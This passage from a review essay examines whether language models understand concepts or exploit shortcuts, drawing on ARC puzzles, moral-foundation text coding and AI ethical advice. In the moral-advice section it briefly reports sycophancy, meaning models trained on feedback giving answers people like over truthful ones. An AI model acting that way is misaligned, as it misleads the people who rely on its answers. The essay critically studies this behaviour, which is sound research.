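With images, the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Graders found visual errors, such as a misplaced object or a confused colour, in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python raised o3's accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because the model could use image-processing software to read the picture. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, similarly traced about 80% of models' failures on ARC-style puzzles to errors of perception. A model that understands "inside" can therefore still fail a puzzle because it miscounts the columns.

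The rule is also easier to get right than the grid. One wrong cell makes a grid incorrect, whereas "remove the top and bottom objects" is correct even if the model knows only roughly where the objects are. The amount of drawing seems to matter with text too. On the "clean up" puzzles, where the solver has to reproduce most of the original grid, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. On the "count" puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. Part of the gap between rules and grids therefore reflects how strictly each was marked. But a model that states the intended rule has still found the right idea, which grid accuracy does not measure.

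### How far to trust the stated rules

The rule a model states may not be the rule it used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it, and more than 90% did. The models were therefore probably not inventing rules unrelated to their answers, but this doesn't show that the rules produced the answers. A model that picked the middle colour and then described its choice in terms of digits would pass this check, and there is evidence from other tasks that a model's stated reasons can differ from its computation. A strip like the fourth one in the table would be a better test, because the model's answer would show which of the two rules it had followed.

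The rules also changed from one run to the next. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the rule received the same grade in all three runs only about 55% of the time. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 test grids (86%), compared with 57% in the single set of runs in the table. An unintended rule is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept, because the model may have it and only sometimes use it.

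The comparison with people is less secure than the table suggests. People described their solution only after they had solved the puzzle, so there is no record of the rules behind their wrong grids. About 19% of the descriptions that went with right grids were missing or too unclear to grade. Excluding these raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of these grids came from unintended or incorrect rules, which is very unlikely, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

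People also saw colours, while the models with the text version were given digits. Nobody has given people the digits to see whether they would find the same shortcuts. The closest comparison is with o3 when it had only images and no Python, where it got only 59 grids right in two sets of runs. Four of those (7%) came with an unintended rule, compared with 21% for text with Python. This suggests that many of the shortcuts came from the digits. However, o3 probably solved only the easier puzzles from images, and another 14 of the 59 rules didn't fit the examples at all.

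*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studies wrong grids without asking anyone for a rule. The researchers looked for short computer programs that produce the same wrong answers as people. In one puzzle, the solver has to copy a grid four times, turning each copy a further 90 degrees. Some people's answers matched a program that left out the turns, and others matched one that used mirror images. Across many puzzles, people's mistakes fell into a limited set of recurring types. This supports the assumption behind Mancoridis and colleagues' keystone sets, that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

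A deeper objection is that an unintended rule that fits every example isn't a logical error. The examples allow more than one rule, and the solver has to guess which one the designers meant. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider such rules incorrect. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer set of puzzles, adds examples to exclude rival rules that its designers notice. If several rules still fit, it counts the one that seems most natural to people as correct. This standard suits ARC, which Chollet built to measure a humanlike form of intelligence. But it means the grades measure how closely a model's guesses resemble people's, so a model could reason well and still get a poor grade.

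An unintended rule can also be very similar to the intended one. Gemini's rule for one "inside and outside" puzzle was to change a magenta cell to black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. This is close to a definition of "outside", since an area is outside a closed shape if you can get from it to the edge without crossing the shape, but the paper treats the rule as a substitute for the concept. The rule would fail on a solid magenta block, whose middle cells don't touch any black area.

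Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in a stack is a much clearer case of a shortcut. The rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which has nothing to do with which shape is underneath. It would still have worked on all of that puzzle's test grids, so even requiring three right answers would not have exposed the shortcut.

### Harder tests of the same puzzles

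By 2026 the best models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models with high scores could also use the rules in other ways, with tasks adapted from the original potemkin study. Each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to write a program that carried out the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make up a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a changed grid to a possible original. A computer graded the answers, so the researchers didn't have to interpret rules stated in words.

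On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the models got between 63% and 89% of the ordinary test grids right but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they got 17% to 64% of the test grids right and passed all five extra tasks on 1% to 8% of the puzzles. Part of the drop comes from random slips adding up over five tasks. However, the models passed all five more often than independent slips would predict, because the tasks tended to be easy or hard together.

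Even after models had written a program that worked on all of a puzzle's original grids, they made errors that are potemkins in Mancoridis and colleagues' sense. On the public puzzles, their error rates were 7% on the judgments, 10% on the backward problems and 16% on the pairs they made up. On the new puzzles, the rates were 19%, 30% and 40%, though from far fewer cases.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell emphasise that about four-fifths of such wrong answers on the public puzzles contradicted the model's own program. But a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program, so this figure adds little to the error rates. They also didn't give people the five tasks. Members of the team checked only that someone could produce the right grid for each new puzzle, so it isn't known how often a person who had found the rule would make the same mistakes.

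Another way to catch unintended rules is to use more test grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, each with ten test grids. The most accurate model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. Some of this gap must come from occasional mistakes in applying the intended rule.

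Results from a much smaller model trained only on these puzzles provide some evidence that unintended rules also contributed. When the model learned from three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%. Fewer unintended rules fit all the examples when there are more of them, but additional examples also give the model more practice.

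Mondorf and colleagues also compared how Qwen3.5-27B represented different puzzles internally. They measured how often two puzzles that shared a feature had more similar representations than two that did not, with 50% expected by chance. At the layer where the pattern was strongest, the figure was 73% for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% for puzzles about the same concept. The model may therefore group puzzles more by what the solver has to do than by the concepts the designers intended. But the researchers did not test whether altering these representations changed the model's answers, so it is unclear whether the model uses them to solve puzzles.

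## Language models that label texts as trained coders do

A grid puzzle comes with a correct grid, so a grader can check the answer before asking about the rule. Social scientists who study what people write usually start without an answer key. To find out how often people in an online forum appeal to authority, for example, they train *coders* to read the comments and label each one. The coders follow a *codebook*, which defines the concept and explains what does and doesn't count. Several coders label each comment independently, and the majority label typically becomes the answer key.

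Authority is one of six *moral foundations*, the basic concerns that one psychological theory says underlie people's moral judgments. The others are care, equality, proportionality, loyalty and purity. In *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, Pita (2026) says coders should label a text as authority if the writer takes a stance on obedience or order, judges people in power by how they use that power or whether they deserve it, or defends or rejects hierarchy or tradition as values. Naming a president or disagreeing with a president's policies isn't enough. Coders can't rely on words such as "duty" or "riot", because these also appear in comments about loyalty and in political talk with no moral content.

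Researchers have long judged coders by whether they agree with each other, and they have applied the same test to language models. Models often do well on it. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) reviews studies in which GPT models labelled tweets 25% better than online crowd workers and identified people's political affiliation with 93% accuracy, better than experts did. Models are also far cheaper than trained coders. Guides now advise social scientists to compare a model's labels with human ones, report F1 and Cohen's kappa, and treat a good result as validation.

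In 1995 the psychologist Samuel Messick described six aspects of construct validity, including the *substantive aspect*, which requires evidence that people's answers come from the process the theory describes. Agreement with trained coders does not provide this evidence. Pita calls a coding instrument *theory-naive* if it reaches its labels without testing the relations that, according to the theory, make up the concept. A model can be theory-naive even with the whole codebook in its prompt, because it may still base its labels on the wording of the text.

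Pita illustrates this with a boy and a robot who find an inscription in a cave about three people who died there. The robot notices the words about death and concludes the inscription is a warning. The boy has learned that a warning is meant to turn readers away from the dead, while a consecration is meant to have them keep the dead present. The inscription includes an instruction to follow the names of the dead, so he decides it is a consecration. Even if the robot had agreed with the boy about every inscription they found, he still wouldn't know whether it had considered this difference.

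### Splitting the codebook into questions

Pita proposes a method called *grain calibration*, where the "grain" is how finely a researcher divides up the concept. It has five steps:

1. Give the model the whole codebook, ask whether each text expresses authority, and calculate F1 against the human labels.
2. Divide the codebook into yes-or-no questions that the model should be able to answer reliably. The model answers each one separately and quotes the words that support its answer.
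3. Combine the answers using a stated rule that comes from the theory.
4. Calculate F1 for the combined answers and compare it with F1 from the first step.
5. If the two differ, revise the questions, make matching changes to the one-step prompt, and repeat.

For authority, four questions determine the label:

| | Question |
|---|---|
| D | Does the text refer to someone in authority or to the social order? |
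| A1 | Does it take a stance on obedience, deference or order? |
| A2 | Does it judge a power-holder's conduct, fitness or legitimacy? |
| A3 | Does it take a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values? |

A text gets the label "authority" if it refers to an authority (D) and either takes a stance on obedience (A1) or judges someone in power (A2). It also gets the label if it takes a stance on hierarchy or tradition in general (A3), even if it mentions nobody in particular. Three more questions, about equality, proportionality and loyalty, help the researcher diagnose mistakes but don't affect the label.

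Some invented comments show how the rule works:

| Comment | D | A1 | A2 | A3 | Authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My neighbour left his dog in a hot car while he watched the president's speech in a bar. Disgusting." | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "The president played golf while the city flooded. He isn't fit for office." | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I think the president's fuel tax is too high." | Yes | No | No | No | No |
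| "Obedience is a virtue that people have forgotten." | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The comment about the dog names a president and expresses moral outrage, but the outrage is about the neighbour. The rule gives (yes and (no or no)) or no, which is no. A model that relies on mentions of powerful people and angry words would wrongly label this comment as authority. It would correctly label the comment about the flood as authority, so only comments like the one about the dog would show that it uses the wrong cues.

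The *recovery gap* is the difference between the two F1 scores:

recovery gap = F1 in one step − F1 from the separate questions

Pita calls a gap below 0.05 closed and a gap of 0.10 or more open. A closed gap means the separate questions reproduce the human labels about as well as the one-step prompt does. An open gap suggests that the model's one-step labels depend on something the theory doesn't include. The gap can also be negative if the model answers the separate questions well but combines the answers badly when it has to do everything in one step.

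The two preprints differ on how to combine the answers. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, which contains no new data, Pita recommends a statistical model that weights each question to match the human labels. The later study uses the fixed rule above, which seems preferable because fitting the weights to human labels builds agreement with those labels into a method that was supposed to go beyond agreement.

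### A test of Portugal's national model

In July 2026 Portugal released AMALIA, a publicly funded language model for European Portuguese. It is a small model, with nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Pita wanted to know whether social scientists could use it to measure what Portuguese speakers value.

The study used 748 Reddit comments that trained coders had already labelled in English. One language model rewrote them in colloquial European Portuguese without seeing the labels, and another checked the result. Pita then compared English back-translations of 120 comments with the originals and found two mistakes. A majority of coders had labelled half of the comments (374) as authority, but the coders were unanimous about only 57 of these, so even trained people often disagreed about the concept.

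Pita tried the method on 300 comments and then *pre-registered* the main study, which means publishing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting the results. No model had yet labelled the remaining 448 comments. On those, AMALIA's recovery gap was 0.358 with Portuguese instructions (95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.434) and 0.436 with English ones (0.358 to 0.511). Both intervals are well above zero.

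The individual F1 scores cover all 748 comments:

| Texts | Model | Instructions | F1 in one step | F1 from the separate questions | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | AMALIA (9 billion parameters) | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Portuguese | AMALIA | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Portuguese | Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| Portuguese | GPT-OSS (120 billion) | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |
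| English | Llama-3.3 | English | 0.697 | 0.643 | 0.054 |
| English | GPT-OSS | English | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.000 |

Pita emphasises that AMALIA's one-step F1 came within six points of models eight to 13 times its size. In that comparison, AMALIA had Portuguese instructions and the larger models had English ones. When all three had English instructions, AMALIA was 10 to 12 points behind.

AMALIA's F1 on the separate questions was about half its one-step F1 with Portuguese instructions, and less than a third of it with English instructions. Pita concludes that only about half of AMALIA's performance can be attributed to the theory and that the rest probably comes from surface cues. GPT-OSS scored almost the same both ways on the same Portuguese comments, so neither the translation nor the questions made the task impossible.

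Pita also predicted that AMALIA's gap would be smaller with Portuguese instructions. It was smaller by 0.078, but the confidence interval (−0.008 to 0.163) included zero, so the result is inconclusive.

Both papers are preprints by Pita alone, who devised the method, divided up the codebook, ran the study and interpreted the results. The interpretation of the gap needs more scrutiny than the numbers. The pre-registration guards against choosing the criteria afterwards, and others could use the published data to check the analysis cheaply, since the whole study cost about 30 euros.

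### Whether the gap reveals a shortcut

AMALIA could also have a large gap because it is bad at answering the separate questions. Its answers to question D suggest that this explains much of the gap. The question is deliberately broad and covers rulers, police, parents, God, laws and "the system". The coders labelled about half of the comments as authority, and nearly all of those should mention something on this list. But AMALIA answered "yes" for only 18% of the 448 comments when the instructions were in Portuguese and 12% when they were in English.

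This seems a strange mistake for a model that relies on the presence of authority figures, as Pita suggests AMALIA does. Such a model should answer "yes" to D too often. The format may have caused the mistake, as in Hu and Frank's grammar tests, because AMALIA had to find and quote supporting words as well as answer. Asking for answers without quotations would test this.

Pita accepts much of this and suggests that questions suited to a model with 120 billion parameters may be too fine-grained for AMALIA, which has nine billion. If AMALIA can't answer the questions, its poor answers are weak evidence about how it reached its one-step labels. Vygotsky's adolescents could sort the blocks correctly and still explain the concept badly. Trained coders might also show a gap between their labels and their answers if they had to answer the seven questions separately, but the study didn't test this.

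The gap also depends on how readily a model answers "yes". When half of the texts are positive, a coder who always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. AMALIA's best score, 0.711, is only slightly higher, even though the model rejected about three-quarters of the comments that every coder had rejected. F1 therefore makes its one-step labels hard to judge.

An extreme case shows how this can distort the gap. Suppose that 224 of the 448 comments are positive, and that a model answers "yes" to all 448 in one step. Its answers to the separate questions pick out 80 of the positives and nothing else:

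- F1 in one step: (2 × 224) / (2 × 224 + 224) = 0.667
- F1 from the separate questions: (2 × 80) / (2 × 80 + 144) = 0.526
- Recovery gap: 0.667 − 0.526 = 0.14

The one-step labels contain no information, while the separate answers are cautious but include no false positives. Pita's criteria still count this gap as open, which wrongly suggests that the one-step labels contain something the theory leaves out. AMALIA's case is less extreme, but its separate answers were also very cautious. Reporting kappa alongside F1 would have made the problem easier to see, because a coder who always says "yes" has a kappa of 0.

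Llama-3.3's results show a related problem. Its gap grew from 0.054 on the English comments to 0.121 on the Portuguese ones, and Pita treats the increase as a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by changing language. But Llama's F1 on the separate questions was slightly higher in Portuguese, 0.649 against 0.643. The gap grew only because its one-step labels agreed better with the coders'. That improvement doesn't seem to count against Llama as a measuring instrument, unless it came from a cue that the translation had strengthened.

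### What a closed gap leaves open

Pita says that a gap near zero shows that a model can reproduce its one-step labels by answering the theory's questions, but doesn't prove that the one-step labels follow the theory. The model might do something quite different when it answers in one step.

Each F1 score summarizes all the labels, so the two scores can match even when the labels don't. Suppose that half of 100 comments are positive. A model mislabels five positives and five negatives when it labels the comments in one step, and five different positives and five different negatives when it answers the separate questions. F1 is 0.90 both times and the gap is zero, but the two methods disagree about 20 comments. Comparing the labels comment by comment would show this disagreement.

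A model could also use the same cue whether it labels a comment in one step or answers separate questions. If it answers "yes" to A2 whenever a comment mentions a president and contains an insult, it can misread the comment about the dog either way. Pita wants each question to be simple enough for the model to answer from surface features of the text. Such questions are easier to answer reliably, but someone has to check that the model uses the right features. The quotations help because a researcher can see whether the insult is about the president or the neighbour.

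GPT-OSS's closed gap is also less independent than it looks. Before the Portuguese study, Pita had revised the prompts in seven rounds against the English labels, and such revisions are meant to reduce the gap. The Portuguese comments were also translated from that same English collection. A new collection, labelled by different coders, would better test whether the gap stays closed.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Karami and colleagues that a simple statistical method could identify moral foundations from a model's internal activity, especially in its middle layers. This suggests that models carry some information about the foundations, but it doesn't show that they use it when they label a text, or that it goes beyond the words typical of each foundation.

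### Evidence from the mistakes

AMALIA's mistakes are better evidence of a shortcut than its recovery gap, because they concern the one-step labels directly. With Portuguese instructions, it labelled 46 of the 448 comments as authority although every human coder had rejected them. Pita had Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, read each of these comments twice, once charitably and once sceptically, and settle any disagreement in a third reading. Claude put 36 of the 46 labels down to surface cues:

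- general moral outrage (14)
- the mere presence of an authority figure (10)
- remarks about equality that resembled remarks about authority (8)
- no identifiable signal (4)

It judged the other ten labels defensible.

The charitable and sceptical readings agreed on only 63% of the comments. Where they agreed, the share of surface cues was even higher, at 88%, so the result doesn't depend on the third reading. But Claude is also a language model, and nobody had checked by Pita's own standard that it applies the concept of authority correctly. Pita describes this part of the analysis as exploratory. A few trained coders could settle most of the doubt by reading the 46 short comments, which would take an afternoon.

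AMALIA's mistakes also can't show how it reached its correct labels. It might recognise genuine judgments of people in power and, separately, label too many angry comments as being about authority. A researcher would need a test made up of dissociating items to find out.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents a large test of this kind for a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that says "yes" whenever all the words of one sentence appear in the other will get only the first of these right. Training favored this shortcut, because it worked in 2,158 of the training examples and failed in only 261.

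McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four did well on the standard test. On the new sentences, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong one, in most cases they were right less than 10% of the time. A model merely confused by the new sentences would have guessed and scored close to 50%, so scores this low are strong evidence that the models were following the shortcut or something very similar.

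Even this result didn't show that the models couldn't do better. Other research had found that BERT did well on grammatical tasks that require telling the subject of a sentence from its object. McCoy and colleagues also reduced the problem by adding sentences like those in their test to the training set. So the models' failure probably had a lot to do with training examples that rarely required them to use word order. Models have improved a lot since 2019, but the design of the test is still useful.

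A similar test for authority could use pairs of comments that share most of their words. The comment about the dog could be paired with one in which the president leaves the dog in the hot car and the writer says such a man shouldn't run a country. A model that responds to outrage and the word "president" would give both comments the same label. This test would be more direct than a recovery gap and would not require the model to answer questions in an unfamiliar format.

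### When the wording of the prompt changes the labels

Rathje and colleagues had GPT-4 label 16,123 Reddit comments for each moral foundation in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (2024). Its accuracy was between 0.899 and 0.980, mainly because each foundation was absent from most comments and GPT-4 correctly labelled it absent. Its F1 score was only 0.534 for care, one of the foundations on which it did relatively well. According to Pita, GPT-4 found just 15% of the comments that the coders had labelled as authority.

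In that study GPT-4 answered a separate question about each foundation. Pita contrasts this with a study by Bulla and colleagues, in which GPT-4 saw all the foundations at once and chose those that applied. There it labelled far too many comments as authority, and only 13% to 19% of those labels were right. Other differences between the studies could have contributed to this. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*. By Pita's account, they changed the prompt but kept the same texts. Without worked examples, the model used the authority label 96% more often than people did, and with examples it used the label 38% less often.

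Pita argues that an instrument whose errors reverse in this way isn't measuring authority. But changing the prompt might affect only how much evidence it takes for the model to answer "yes". A strict teacher and a lenient one can rank essays in the same order and still pass different numbers of students. A researcher could test this by asking the model to rate each comment from 1 to 10 under both prompts. If the order of the comments stays the same, the prompt has changed the threshold for answering "yes" and not the concept.

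Against this, Pita points out that the labels for care stayed stable when the prompts changed. But thresholds might matter less for care because it has fewer borderline cases. The best human coder agreed with the others at an F1 of 0.87 for care but only 0.67 for authority. Either way, the reversals are a serious practical problem. With one prompt, a social scientist counting appeals to authority could report twice as many as trained coders would find, and with another, far too few.

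### When people use the same cues

A model can also agree with people because both rely on the same misleading cue. Researchers can detect this only if they know the right answer from another source. *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (Matz, Peters and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of 964 four-minute speed dates between students. The right answers came from the students, who said after the event which partners they wanted to exchange contact details with, and 23% of the pairs matched.

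ChatGPT read transcripts of the dates and rated how likely each pair was to match. Its ratings correlated with the actual matches at only 0.12, about the same as the ratings of people who read the transcripts (0.13). People who watched videos of the dates did better, at 0.31. But ChatGPT's ratings correlated more strongly with those of the human judges, at 0.21 to 0.35, than with the actual matches.

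The words in the transcripts help to explain this:

| | Correlation with ChatGPT's ratings | Correlation with human judges' ratings | Correlation with actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone, such as "good" and "love" | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Negations, such as "not" and "never" | −0.29 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Number of words | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Both ChatGPT and the judges gave higher ratings to dates with a positive tone, although tone had very little to do with who matched. Pita cites the study as a case of people and a model making the same mistake, but gives negations as the example. Positive tone is a much better example, because the human judges hardly relied on negations in their ratings.

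ChatGPT and the judges may have agreed partly because both used cues that show how pleasant a conversation was. Two people can have a friendly conversation without wanting to meet again, and the judges who read transcripts predicted the students' own ratings of their dates better than they predicted matches.

Matz and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate 13 features of each date, such as humour and common interests. Together these ratings explained about twice as much of the variation in matches as ChatGPT's direct prediction. Pita takes this as support for dividing a judgment into parts. The result is encouraging, but the researchers used the actual matches to set each feature's weight, while ChatGPT made its direct prediction without that information.

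Labels for authority can't be checked against an outcome such as an exchange of contact details, so the coders' labels are the only standard. If the coders tend to see authority wherever people are angry at a politician, a model that does the same will score well. Pita suggests that the separate questions could sometimes expose such a mistake in the coders' labels, but warns that this would require independent reasons to trust the questions. Otherwise, a disagreement between the questions and the coders could come from an error in either.

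### When the errors depend on who is speaking

Researchers often label texts to compare groups of people, and the pattern of a model's errors can then matter more than their number. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of them, using a codebook that distinguished *ambitions*, concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from *aspirations*, such as living with dignity.

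The best language model, GPT-3.5, had an average F1 of 0.414 over 19 labels. It overused most labels, some much more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as common in the model's. The errors also varied with the people interviewed. GPT-3.5's labels suggested that parents were more likely to have low educational ambitions for sons than for daughters, but the sociologists' labels provided no evidence for this.

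Because these labels are wrong, they don't show that a model can give correct labels for the wrong reasons. Pita argues that the model was responding to features of the text that vary with refugee status or a child's sex, but acknowledges that the study doesn't identify the cause. Translation may have contributed. Some interviews were conducted in Rohingya, then translated into Bengali and, by machine, into English. That could make errors more common for refugees, though it wouldn't explain a difference between sons and daughters. The models were also early ones, but the peer-reviewed version (2025) adds Llama 3 and reaches the same conclusion.

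Ashwin and colleagues recommend training small programs on some of the sociologists' labels instead. These programs had an average F1 of 0.542, and their errors varied with interviewees' characteristics for only one of the 19 labels. The recommendation is good practical advice, but the programs' success complicates the argument about validity. They matched the experts better than GPT-3.5 did and gave less misleading comparisons between groups, even though they use almost no theory. They never receive the codebook and may work from little more than counts of words and short phrases.

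This may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether refugees and hosts differ. But a program that has learned which words accompany religious aspirations in these interviews could fail with parents in another country who express the same hopes differently, while a coder who understands the concept should be able to adapt. A researcher can check whether the program still works by labelling a sample of the new interviews by hand, without knowing how the program reaches its labels.

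Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks found a similar neglect of construct validity in tests of the models themselves. Pita notes that such reviews are about whether a test measures an ability of the model, whereas a coding study uses the model to measure something in a text. Both issues arise when one language model grades another. AMALIA's developers built their own tests of European Portuguese and, according to Pita, had another language model score the answers. High scores are good evidence of AMALIA's Portuguese only if the questions cover the right things and the grading model can recognise good European Portuguese.

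## Moral advice that matches an ethicist's

In a study first released as *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans rate advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. The advice came from either GPT-4o or Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' letters in the New York Times column The Ethicist. The raters did not know that a language model had written any of it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

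In another part of the study, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgments written by either GPT-3.5-turbo or other participants. They rated the model's explanations higher and agreed with its judgments more often, although the differences were small.

The raters judged how good the advice seemed to them, not whether GPT-4o's advice matched Appiah's. If Appiah's advice to a woman is to confront her sister and the model's is to let the matter drop, both answers can get high marks. The raters could not check whether following the advice would turn out well, or how the model had produced its answer.

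The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that such ratings even show that the advice was good. He says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that people who read a dilemma quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about at length. The objection is fair, though it would apply equally if the raters had preferred Appiah.

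### How advice can seem good

Language models can please raters without understanding the dilemma. Developers train them with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which adjusts a model to produce answers people prefer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) notes that models trained to match users' beliefs have started to give appealing answers rather than truthful ones, a behaviour called *sycophancy*. This training comes close to optimising for high ratings, so high ratings are weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a columnist.

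Style may also explain part of GPT-4o's advantage, since it used more moral and positive language than Appiah. A similar dispute followed *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates without knowing which were which, and they thought GPT-4's were better. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the way the model writes.

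Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with several of these problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that differences in style would matter less. They also chose 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have trained on Appiah's answers. Some of Dillion and colleagues' dilemmas were old enough that GPT-4o could have trained on his answers to them.

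The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with experience in ethics. Some rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored an estimated 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). Others saw both pieces of advice side by side and had to pick the more useful one, and they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time.

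The panel's members were used to thinking about ethical problems, which partly answers Marcus's objection. They picked GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time. But only 11 experts made these choices, and the confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so the result is compatible with a clear preference for either source.

Giving GPT-4 a reply to imitate makes the comparison of content fairer, but it also shows the model how a good answer is put together. Terwiesch told Scientific American that GPT-4 had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", and that a persuasive adviser can also convince people that the advice is good.

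### Acceptable advice and the reasons for it

Writing in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test more than whether a model's advice is acceptable. They distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to return a lost wallet may do the right thing, but not because the wallet belongs to somebody else.

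This is a stricter idea of competence than Millière and Rathkopf's, because for Haas and colleagues it also matters what the answers depend on.

The *facsimile problem* is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data, while *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) emphasises that the model may lack stable commitments. A model can have one of these faults without the other. If it has memorised the standard answer to a famous dilemma, it may give that answer every time, whereas a thoughtful person may reason about the dilemma and still change her mind overnight.

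Moral decisions also depend on many considerations at once, and the same act can be right in one setting and wrong in another. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie keeps her surprise party secret. Norms also vary between cultures. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the researchers think testing for this may eventually require a global effort.

The proposed tests are meant to separate moral reasons from the cues that usually accompany them. Testers should write unusual cases that a model is unlikely to have seen in training and produce many versions of each, changing one detail at a time, to see whether the model's verdict changes when the detail matters and stays the same when it doesn't. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* gives the age of the person affected and the cost of a mistake as examples of details to change. A detail such as the day of the week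 shouldn't affect whether a lie is wrong.

### A father who donates sperm to his son

In one of the unusual cases, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. Biologically, the child would be the son's half-sibling. The donation raises different moral considerations from incest, though it sounds similar. A model that condemns it as incest may be responding only to words it has learned to associate with forbidden acts.

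Moore and Gottlieb's lecture slides, *Moral evaluations*, give two versions of a similar case, in which an infertile man's father agrees to help him have a child. In one, the father insists on having sex with the man's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents.

Most people would judge these versions very differently. But the versions differ in both sex and secrecy, so a model could get them right by objecting to any mention of intercourse. A set of invented cases that all take place at a clinic separates the possibilities better:

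| Case | Someone who judges by consent and honesty | Someone who objects to anything that resembles incest |
|---|---|---|
| The husband's father donates, and everyone agrees | Acceptable | Wrong |
| The husband's father donates, and the wife hides it from her husband | Wrong | Wrong |
| A stranger donates, and everyone agrees | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A stranger donates, and the wife hides it from her husband | Wrong | Acceptable |

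The father's open donation and the stranger's secret one are dissociating items, cases on which the two judges would disagree. Moving the appointment from Monday to Tuesday would not tell the judges apart, because neither would change their verdict. A model that objected to anything resembling incest would therefore give the same verdict every time in a test that changed only irrelevant details.

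A model could also pass all four cases by condemning anything secret. The surprise party would reveal this, because it is a secret that hardly anyone objects to.

The table is based on the assumption that consent and honesty determine whether a donation is acceptable, which not everyone accepts. Some people object to any donation within a family, perhaps because of how it could affect the child. A model that produced the same objection and gave that reason wouldn't obviously be following a cue. The donation case has now appeared in *Nature*, in the press and in lecture slides, so future models may be trained on discussions of it.

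### Rewording the question and adding detail

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with lay people and professional philosophers. They scored several parts of moral reasoning separately, including whether a person or model picked out the morally relevant features of a case, gave them suitable weight, and combined them into a judgment. On ready-made cases, the models generally did better than the lay people. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several of the models did significantly worse than people on these.

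People who write to an advice column like The Ethicist have usually worked out what is troubling them and left out most of the rest, so the columnist gets a case with the relevant facts already selected. Good advice on such letters is therefore weak evidence that a model could find those facts itself. However, a model that failed on the longer scenarios might have overlooked a fact rather than misjudged its importance. The researchers could check this by pointing out the fact and asking for a new judgment.

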